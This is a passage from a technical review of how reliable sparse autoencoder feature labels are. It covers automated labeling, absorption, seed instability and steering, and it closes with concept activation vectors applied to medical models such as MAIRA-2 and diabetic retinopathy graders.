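One in five random directions got a passing name. The passages that activate a random direction most strongly will often have something in common by accident, and a language model is good at finding it. So if a name passes the standard test, that is fairly weak evidence that the feature stands for anything. (The comparison also favors the SAE a little, because its features had already passed a test and the others had not.)

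When the active passages ranged evenly from weak to strong activation, most of the accidental successes disappeared, as did almost half of the SAE's successes. For features that Shen used to predict the size of a trial, the SAE's pass rate fell from 38% to 16%, compared with 7% for both neurons and random directions. The harder test is closer to what a clinician needs, because weak activations may correspond to mild or doubtful cases, where a clinician would most want the label to be accurate.

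Even a name that passes testing can be wrong for a particular document. In a rectal cancer trial that Shen presents, the feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" is most active on the passage "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". This feature is present in 74% of the test trials, which suggests that it responds to much more than its name covers. Shen also tested the names only on eligibility criteria, the rules about who may join a trial, but applied them to whole trial documents, including titles and study designs.

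### When researchers judge the labels

Kim and colleagues sorted features into groups themselves rather than relying on a language model as the final judge. For each feature, they collected 20 active passages and three labels, each written by a different language model. A feature was "well explained" if the labels fitted all its active passages and distinguished them from inactive ones. If the passages shared a pattern that the labels missed, the labels were at fault. If the passages had nothing in common, the feature itself was noisy. Two features could also divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. For example, one feature was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Labels can describe both features accurately, so the problem shows up only when somebody compares the two.

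| | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy feature | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Labels missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Concept divided arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The three columns are similar, but very little in them comes directly from human judgment. The researchers spent about two hours each settling the categories of between 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on those judgments then sorted more than 16,000 others. For most of the sorting, it used eleven numbers per feature, such as the automated scores and how far the three labels agreed, rather than the passages or the labels themselves.

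Kim and colleagues checked the results on 233 features that one of them had reviewed more slowly, with suggestions from a language model. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each category, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The researchers' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. The system sends researchers the features it classifies with the least confidence, so the 233 include many hard cases and the classifier is probably better on ordinary ones. Still, I'd treat "about half" as a rough estimate, and the agreement between the columns may come partly from the shared method.

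Many features that look incoherent to a person have respectable automated scores. In the same check, a rule that used only the scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and 10% as noisy. The researchers' sessions, including the classifier's part, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

People can be swayed by labels too. One researcher read the generated descriptions before the passages and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". In one case the description was "missing", and on a closer look the researcher found phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where an earlier suggestion biases later judgment. The two researchers who started from the passages didn't have this problem. The label "missing" may also have been right, and the pattern hard to see.

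In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) came across bad labels while training language models to describe a feature directly from its direction. They used labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and automated labels. A judge model compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label, and Li and colleagues looked through 100 descriptions that the judge model rated completely unrelated to the label.

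In 43.5% of these cases, the original label was wrong or too vague. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model described it as comparisons and contrasts. The trained model was wrong in another 27% of cases, the feature was active too rarely to describe well in 18%, and the judge was wrong in 11%.

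Li and colleagues picked only cases where two descriptions clashed, which is where bad labels are most likely to turn up, so the 43.5% figure can't be applied to all of Neuronpedia's labels. Their sample of 100 would also miss any case where the trained model had learned to make the same mistake as the original labeler, because the two descriptions would agree.

### One label for many features

None of these tests checks whether a label picks out one feature from the others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 features from two language models and found that they shared only 235 labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82% of features had the same label as at least one other. If $n_a$ features share the label $a$, and $N$ is the total number of features, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

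$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

which is like having to choose between about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7$).

Researchers wrote these labels by hand, so the figure doesn't measure how often automated labels fail. McCann expects automated labels to be worse but has not measured them. The collection also focuses heavily on grammar, so labels are more likely to repeat than in a random sample. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers across the two models, so some may serve the same function in different places, in which case the shared label would be correct.

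The medical SAEs have the problem too, though it's harder to measure. Shen estimates that about 15% of the names are near-duplicates. In MAIRA-2, 17 features share a vague label about comparing current and prior images, which fits none of them well (F1 of 0.50). Two other features share the label "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one side of the diaphragm sits too high), but both score above 0.85. A radiologist can use either one to see what the model detected. But a radiologist who wants to change how the model reports a raised diaphragm can't tell from the label which feature to change, or whether to change both.

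McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. The test pairs each feature with those that are active on the most similar texts, and collects texts that activate only one feature in each pair. A judge who reads the label should favor the texts that activate the labeled feature. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, against another plural-noun feature. The test needs roughly 32 times as many judge calls as ordinary detection. A suggestion that needs fewer calls is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too blunt for medical use, since it would halve the scores of both hemidiaphragm labels although both are accurate.

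### What would a better language model fix?

A label can get a bad score because of a poor judge, a poor labeler, too few examples, or a noisy feature. All the figures above come from labelers that were cheap or are now quite old (GPT-4o, deepseek-v4-flash, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini), so it matters which of these problems a better labeler would fix.

The judge is the easiest part to improve. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests (the kind with highlighted words) stored on Neuronpedia. On the same 500 features of GPT-2 small, a small, old language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.864, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812. Because both judges scored the same features, some of the apparent failures must have been the judge's errors.

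The test also has a flaw that a better judge wouldn't fix. In 91% of the active examples, the word that activated the feature most was exactly in the middle. Chen found that a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle word is highlighted would score 0.979, far above either judge. Chen had to reconstruct which words were highlighted, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. On a more cautious assumption about the inactive examples, the rule would score 0.880, close to the judges' average of 0.838. The judges rarely seem to have used this shortcut, though only 16 examples per judge could show whether they did. Either way, we can't tell much about a label from a score in the 0.8s without comparing it with the score of a rule that ignores the label.

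Chen also tested the labels on natural passages without the position cue, asking the judge to predict how active the feature is on each word. With the right labels, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.013 when labels were swapped between features. A smaller open model reached 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with swapped ones. The labels therefore carry information, and the better judge predicted activity more accurately from them. Even Jev's correlation is modest, and the test doesn't show whether the rest of the shortfall comes from the labels or the features.

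A better labeler would bring only a modest improvement. In the table from Kim and colleagues, labels that missed a pattern account for only 5% to 9% of features. If a perfect labeler fixed all of these and nothing else changed, the well-explained share would rise from 45–51% to about 53–56%. That estimate has all the weaknesses of the classifier, but the researchers' own judgments support the same conclusion, with 61 verdicts of "noisy feature" and 20 of "missed pattern".

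Other evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether a better labeler would help. van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, but neither is a top model, so the comparison can't show what a much stronger labeler could do. Li and colleagues found that a trained 70-billion-parameter model described features no better than an 8-billion one, with a correlation of about 0.45 for both. But the large model was describing the features of a different, smaller model and never saw any passages, so this isn't quite a test of a better labeler.

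Labelers trained on existing labels can learn the mistakes in those labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) begins by training on Neuronpedia's default labels, as Li and colleagues did. Li and colleagues' trained models still did slightly better than the labels they had learned from (0.45 against 0.43), perhaps because random errors partly cancel out over many examples.

A better labeler would probably help most with MAIRA-2, because its labeler had no access to the X-rays. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using a model that reads X-rays well, but note that few such models were available.

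Labels can also be wrong because the labeler has too few examples. The 18% in Li and colleagues' analysis were features active less than 0.001% of the time, and a model can't work out much from a handful of passages. More text would help, as would letting the labeler make its own tests. One of Kim's researchers asked for a way to do such tests, a box to type in a sentence and see whether the feature responds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, refines them and ranks them. An agent like this could easily write new sentences about a rare disease, but realistic new X-rays of one are much harder to make, and hospitals may not have many real ones.

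Some features would remain noisy whatever the labeler, because no label can be accurate for a feature that doesn't match a concept. Shen's comparison gives the clearest evidence, because it used the same labeler, judge and tests for SAE features and random directions. On the harder test, 25% of SAE features passed, compared with 4% of random directions, so the pass rate depends a lot on the features themselves. Better SAEs might raise the 25%.

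Some of the features rated "noisy" may be interpretable. In Kim and colleagues' study, the rating means that a researcher saw no common pattern in 20 passages, and a stronger model reading 2,000 might see one. They also acknowledge that the category could include features with several separate meanings, and features that make sense only by their effect on the model's output. For example, a feature that is active on both wound infections and the word "and" would look like noise to anyone searching for a single pattern, and it would need two labels.

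## Features that mix concepts or capture only part of one

A feature can have an accurate label and still miss patients the label should cover, or respond weakly to unrelated things. Both are forms of polysemantic residue, the unrelated or partial meanings that remain in a feature after SAE training, which is meant to separate them.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting divides one concept among several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, had one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". They don't see this as much of a problem, since anyone can spot both features and use them together. Splitting becomes more awkward as the number of features grows. For example, a hypothetical hospital model's SAE might have features for pneumonia,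 urinary infection and wound infection but none for infection in general. An infection-control nurse would then have to find all the separate features before counting infected patients.

MAIRA-2, the X-ray reporting model, seems to have features that capture only part of a concept. Two of its features are labeled "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", and a third has nearly the same label. One of the first two was active at only 159 of 500,000 sampled positions, and its label had an F1 of 0.97. The third was active at 14,739 positions, and its label had an F1 of 0.82. So the best label probably belongs to a feature that covers only a small part of the finding. Bouzid and colleagues counted seven such repetitions of a label among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85.

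Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" did. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but removing it had little effect if they first deleted the part of its direction that pointed towards "S". The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

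In an invented clinical example, an "infection" feature does not activate on notes about sepsis because a separate sepsis feature activates on them instead. Suppose 5% of notes mention an infection and a tenth of those describe sepsis. The "infection" feature would find 90% of the infection notes and might make no false alarms, but it would miss all the sepsis notes. The usual label test would rarely reveal this gap. Only about one in 200 of the notes where the feature is inactive describes sepsis, so a random sample of 100 inactive notes often contains none, and the label "infection" would keep its high score.

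Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was worse in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at once. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cases where the main feature is only partly active and cases where several features together make up the difference.

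The number of features allowed to be active also affects which errors a feature makes. The first-letter features had high precision and low recall when few features could be active, and the reverse when many could. A hospital might care a lot whether a feature misses patients or raises false alarms, but the people who train SAEs usually choose the number of active features for other reasons, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

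### Why sparsity training leaves gaps

Training favors a hole in the infection feature, which stays off on sepsis notes, because the hole makes the SAE's activity sparser. Suppose a model represents infection and sepsis as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a sepsis note contains both, since every patient with sepsis has an infection. An SAE with a clean feature for each concept reconstructs the note perfectly with both features active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. An SAE whose sepsis feature points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, using only that feature at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty on total activity is therefore $2\lambda$ for the clean SAE and $1.41\lambda$ for the one with the hole. In a TopK SAE, the clean version uses two of the $K$ active features allowed, and the other uses one.

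*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows more generally that in an ideally trained dictionary, no feature is active only when another particular feature is also active. All labradors are dogs, so a "labrador" feature can't coexist with a "dog" feature that covers all dogs. Training can drop the general feature (splitting) or narrow it to "dogs of the other breeds" (absorption). Many medical concepts are nested in the same way, since cardiogenic shock is always shock, and a cribriform gland that counts towards a Gleason grade is always pattern 4.

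The proof assumes the penalty on total activity and ignores the limits of a real encoder, so real SAEs could behave differently. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs among about 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the rule on the kind of text used for training.

More features don't help, because a wide enough dictionary would have a separate feature for every distinct direction in the data. In another invented example, a "pneumonia" feature could become "pneumonia on a ventilator", then "pneumonia on a ventilator after surgery". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when researchers doubled the size of an SAE, only a third of the larger SAE's features represented new concepts.

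Sparsity can also erase the specific concepts and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) works out when this happens for a family of related concepts. Let each active feature cost $\lambda$, and suppose an input contains $k$ members of the family, each with detail of size $\alpha$ that the shared family direction lacks. Separate features cost $k\lambda$. One shared feature costs $\lambda$, plus $k\alpha^2$ for the lost detail. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

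$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for a patient with two infections and $1.25\alpha^2$ for a patient with five. So an SAE could describe the patients with the most complicated infections in the least detail.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to training for sparsity on each input separately. The objective doesn't require the "infection" feature to behave the same way on a sepsis note as on a pneumonia note. The paper adds a penalty for this inconsistency and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

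### Concepts that occur together

Composition merges concepts that can occur separately but often appear together, such as "red" and "triangle" in a "red triangle" feature. As before, the SAE uses one active feature instead of two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to see whether they had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy and German. Each feature had about four parts on average, and together the parts accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions.

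One MAIRA-2 feature has the label "Comparison with prior images and mention of healed rib fractures", with an F1 of 0.86. A radiologist would treat these as two separate concepts. Healed fractures may come up most often when there is an older image to compare with. A hypothetical case with worse consequences is a model that has a feature for "confusion after a hip fracture" but none for delirium in general. A ward that used this feature to look for delirium would miss it in patients who hadn't broken a hip.

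Doctors also combine concepts. They use the term "cardiorenal syndrome" for heart failure and kidney failure that make each other worse, because the combination changes the treatment. A feature that combines concepts is a problem when the concepts tend to appear together in the data but practitioners don't act on the combination. The SAE's objective can't distinguish such features from ones that match a combination practitioners use.

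Some clinical features cover far more than two concepts. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied a model that reads patient records as a series of coded events. In a middle layer, the average feature was active on about 30 kinds of event. For 92% of features, more than half of the activity came from one category, but the categories were as broad as "laboratory tests" and "medications". The paper calls this a weaker property than having one concept per feature.

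### Weak activity and unexplained activity

A feature's strongest activations may fit its label while its weak ones come from something unrelated. An SAE has far more features than the model has neurons, so the feature directions must overlap, and activity along one affects the scores of others. Suppose a "pneumonia" feature's encoder direction has a dot product of 0.2 with the direction for heavy smoking. If smoking has strength 5 in a patient's note, it adds 1 to the pneumonia score. With a constant offset of −0.7, the pneumonia feature activates at 0.3 even if the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

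How much this matters depends on how the features are used. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activities when they are. Two features that overlap heavily but never occur together don't interfere at all. In their experiments, SAEs with tightly constrained encoders had less overlap between features that are active together, while more flexible encoders tolerated it. Leakage of this kind could be one reason why so many of Shen's names failed once the test included weak activations.

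Features can also change meaning on unfamiliar data. Dorrell applied the GPT-2 SAE, which was trained on web pages, to computer code. A feature that covers islands and beaches on web pages was active on the indentation in nested code. More feature pairs also broke the optimality rule as the text became less like the training data. A label based on general text may therefore be wrong for hospital notes, and Dorrell suggests the rule as a check for this that takes little compute.

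Finally, SAE features leave out part of the model's activity. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activations, so much of what is missing is systematic. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. Suppose a model represents necrotizing fasciitis, a rare infection that destroys tissue, but its SAE has no feature for it. A surgeon searching the feature list might wrongly conclude that the model can't recognize the disease. But Dorrell's theory suggests that when a subtype occurs only with its parent concept, training pulls the subtype's direction into the parent's feature instead of leaving it all in the error. A "shock" feature could therefore lean towards cardiogenic shock without any sign of this in its label.

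### Nested dictionaries and hierarchies

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific features side by side. Bussmann and colleagues train one dictionary of features but require several of its opening portions to rebuild the activations on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left(f(x)_{0:m}\,W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{0:m} + b^{\mathrm{dec}}\right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

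Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of portion sizes, $f(x)_{0:m}$ is the activity of the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is an extra term that standard TopK training also uses. Suppose "infection" is among the first 1,000 features and "sepsis" comes later. If "infection" is inactive on a sepsis note, the first 1,000 features reconstruct that note poorly, so training favors keeping "infection" active.

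In a toy model with known concepts, the Matryoshka SAE recovered general features that fired wherever their concepts were present, while an ordinary SAE's general features missed some cases. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. In work on clinical models, *Glyph* uses the same nesting because standard TopK SAEs learned only fine-grained features and missed the broader concepts of the clinical hierarchy.

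Bouzid and colleagues also used a Matryoshka SAE for MAIRA-2, but found that they had reversed the group sizes, putting the largest group first. The innermost group therefore held half of the 16,384 features and was under much less pressure to learn general ones. They think the mistake made the features slightly less interpretable, so the repeated labels in MAIRA-2 are weak evidence of what correct nesting would do.

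Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six kinds of SAE, mostly on models of everyday photographs and their captions. They argue that in a good hierarchy, a broad feature should be active whenever one of its narrower features is, and usually at least as strongly. In a clinical example they didn't test, the "shock" feature should be active for every patient for whom "cardiogenic shock" is active.

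About a third of the features in an ordinary TopK SAE already formed sensible families. But in most SAEs the families had only two levels, so they might include "shock" and "cardiogenic shock" but no narrower feature for shock caused by a heart attack. Only a variant that nests the number of active features, rather than the dictionary size, had many features at the third level or deeper (about 1,150, compared with 80 or fewer for the others). In another design, which imposed a hierarchy during training, the features meant to be narrower were often the more general ones.

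They also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the broad feature stays active but weakens as the narrow one strengthens. The Matryoshka variants reduced cases where the broad feature was completely inactive, but not this weakening. In the shock example, the clearest cases of cardiogenic shock would have the weakest "shock" activity, so an alert with a threshold on that feature might miss textbook cases and catch doubtful ones.

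Some families also came from the image model rather than the SAE. One SAE put angels among the birds, and another family called "pool" contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, because the image model had learned from captions. In an invented example, a hospital model could similarly group discharge from a ward with discharge from a wound. Grandien and colleagues measured these families using image similarity and activity patterns, not people's judgments, so a family that scores well may not match how an expert would group the concepts.

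### How far separately trained dictionaries agree

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points (seeds) find only some of the same features, which suggests that features aren't simply the concepts a model uses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in the seed. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none.

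The kind of SAE makes a large difference, as these figures from Gerasimov and colleagues show.

| Kind of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Found in at least 95% of runs | Found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Nested TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

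With longer training, the share of features found in almost no other run leveled off at about 8%, even with ten times as much data. Those features mattered less to the model's predictions and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, so a clinician may not miss them much.

The unstable features rarely match individually across runs, but together they cover much the same region of the model's activations. In a hypothetical medical example, two SAEs might cover the same infections, with one dividing them by organ and the other by bacterium. A clinician could recognize both sets of labels, but neither would be the model's own way of dividing infections. Agreement across runs doesn't establish that a feature reflects the model's own division either, because training can favor a gap in a feature's coverage and reproduce it in every run.

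An earlier study by Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found 47% to 63% in five models. These studies differ in model, dictionary size and amount of training, so the 75% for GPT-2 is probably not a good guess for a new medical model.

Automated labels only partly indicate whether a feature is unstable. In a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features but 11% of those for stable ones. However, a label's high detection score doesn't show that the feature is reproducible. When the researchers trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, few features reappeared across runs,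 but labels could still get high detection scores.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten language models, the features the model relied on most were less reproducible than randomly chosen features. In the worst affected model, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicted text when that feature was ablated.

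The cause is a handful of extremely large values, called massive activations, which language models produce at a few positions and use to control attention. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of all variation lies along the single direction these values create. One feature could represent this direction, but so could countless combinations of partly aligned features whose other parts cancel out. A TopK SAE doesn't favor any one combination, so each run finds a different one. Removing one feature from the combination upsets the cancellation and damages the output, so the feature looks vital.

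The same direction inflates the usual measure of quality. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of everything else}}{\text{unexplained share of the total}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For an image model, the unexplained shares were 1.3% overall and 34% outside the dominant direction. If a medical paper reports 99% of variance explained, its SAE may therefore still miss a large part of the clinical content.

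Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In one of them, Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC of automated labels for the 100 most important features rose from 0.55, little better than guessing, to 0.73. For an existing SAE, excluding the 1% to 4% of features aligned with that direction from the ranking works nearly as well. But agreement between whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why the top-ranked features are unreliable but don't explain seed dependence in general.

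### Steering as a test of residue

If a feature represents only one concept, increasing its activity should change that concept in the output and nothing else. Bouzid and colleagues tested this with 67 MAIRA-2 features, which they chose to give this kind of steering the best chance of working. Most had an F1 above 0.85. For each feature, they added ten times its direction to the model's activations at every position while the model wrote reports for 7,906 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o then compared each report with the original and scored the changes to the target concept and to everything else.

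For the most successful feature, 11.3% of reports changed only in the target concept. Across all features, about 35% of cases showed no change. For three features, labeled rib fractures, scoliosis and immediate notification by telephone, more than half of the reports changed in other ways, with almost no change to the target.

In one case, raising the telephone feature added fluid around the left lung and a small pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) to a report that had said there was no pneumothorax. Bouzid and colleagues regard neither finding as directly related to the label. But radiologists telephone when they find something urgent, such as a new pneumothorax, so the feature may combine the call with the findings that prompt it. That would be composition, though one example can't establish it. The scoliosis feature is harder to explain this way, since raising it added surgical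 wires and calcified lymph nodes "consistent with known sarcoidosis" to a normal report.

Even the successes raise concerns. In one report, the feature with the 11.3% figure, which describes clear lungs, replaced a new opacity "concerning for pneumonia" with a statement that the lungs were clear. The judge gave this full marks because nothing else had changed.

Bouzid and colleagues only speculate about the reasons. The features may mix concepts, through splitting, absorption or composition, or MAIRA-2 may represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. The labels may also be wrong, and GPT-4o may have misjudged the changes.

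The scoring also has problems. Raising a "pleural effusion" feature should change nothing in a report that already describes fluid around both lungs, so some of the 35% may be correct behavior. Other reports contained little more than "no significant interval change" before steering. Steering made them fuller, and the scoring counted this as a large unwanted change. Some side effects also reflect real links between diseases. When the effusion feature added an effusion, it also added partial lung collapse, and the two often occur together.

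The steering method may also be at fault. It pushes every position by the same amount, including words unrelated to the finding, and Bouzid and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to change and by how much. They also point to a benchmark in which almost all steering methods did far worse than prompting or retraining the model, so poor results are common even outside medicine. Features that were active more often tended to respond better to steering (a rank correlation of 0.40), which they think is because the model has learned frequent concepts better. Steering with a random direction of the same length would help separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the push. If the random direction changed as many unrelated findings as the scoliosis feature did, we could attribute the sarcoidosis mostly to the size of the push.

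## Starting from the practitioner's concept with concept activation vectors

With concept activation vectors (CAVs), a person chooses a concept first and then looks for it in the model, which reverses the order of SAE labeling. A pathologist could use one to test whether a model responds to cribriform glands. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a test called TCAV (Testing with CAVs), which estimates whether moving the model's activations towards the concept would change its prediction.

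### Building a direction and testing it

The researcher starts with a set of examples that show the concept and a set of counterexamples, which are usually random images. The sets can be small. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues built some concepts from 30 pictures they found with a search engine. The examples don't have to come from the model's training data, and the model needs no retraining.

Next, the researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

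Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Retinal photographs that show bleeding give activations around (5, 5), and photographs without bleeding give activations around (2, 1). The difference between the centers is (3, 4). If the photographs scatter evenly around each center, the boundary between the two groups is perpendicular to the line joining the centers, so the CAV is (3, 4) scaled to length 1, or (0.6, 0.8).

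The researcher then measures how the output changes along this direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for input $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

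where $v_C^l$ is the CAV. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score rises as each neuron's activation rises. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. If the images of class $k$ are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the sensitivity is positive and as 0 otherwise.

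Here are four invented photographs of severe retinal disease, with the sensitivity along the CAV and along a slightly different direction.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Three of the four sensitivities along the CAV are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so photograph A counts no more than B, even though its sensitivity is ten times as large.

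Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A score near 0.5 means the direction raises the class score for about half of the images and lowers it for the rest. The test rejected a "dotted" direction that had scored highly for zebras in one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of CAVs built from random images instead of with 0.5.

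The test is fairly easy to pass. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, that average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, so a negligible effect would pass. The runs also share the same concept examples, so if those examples have something else in common, such as the camera that took them, all 500 directions will reflect it.

TCAV scores can also be unstable. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), one run may give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5 for the same model and concept. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples, and found the same in experiments on images, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often levels off however large N becomes. They trace this to images whose sensitivity is close to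 zero, like photograph C in the table. Turning the direction by 16 degrees flips the sign of C's sensitivity, which lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

They recommend averaging over many runs, each with a modest number of counterexamples, to get a stable score. For a stable direction, which matters more for steering, they recommend a single run with as many counterexamples as possible and a simpler formula that subtracts the average of the counterexamples from the average of the examples. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the instability to the yes-or-no count, and warns that averaging several runs takes more computation and makes the scores underconfident.

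### The diabetic retinopathy case

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from 0 (none) to 4 (the proliferative stage, in which new blood vessels grow). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues studied a model that assigns these grades to retinal photographs, and used TCAV to test whether the model responds to the signs doctors look for. At level 4, TCAV scores were high for signs of that level and low for an irrelevant one.

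At level 1, the results only partly matched the doctors' criteria. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls, are the expected sign at this level, and they scored high. But so did a finding abbreviated as HMA, which is more common at level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

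This was an early sign that a clinician could use such scores to criticize a model in clinical terms. But the scores explain the model's errors less directly than they seem to. A high HMA score for level 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the model's score for level 1, which by itself would favor a level 1 grade. The model would overgrade the eye only if the same move raised the level 2 score even more. The HMA direction may also have partly represented microaneurysms, since eyes with worse disease tend to have several findings at once.

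Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, studied the same question with public data and a different model. For each of six findings, they used 45 photographs with the finding and 45 without, and balanced the other findings between the two groups, which makes this kind of mixing less likely. They repeated the test with 20 sets of counterexamples. At level 1, microaneurysms were the most important concept, as the grading criteria would predict.

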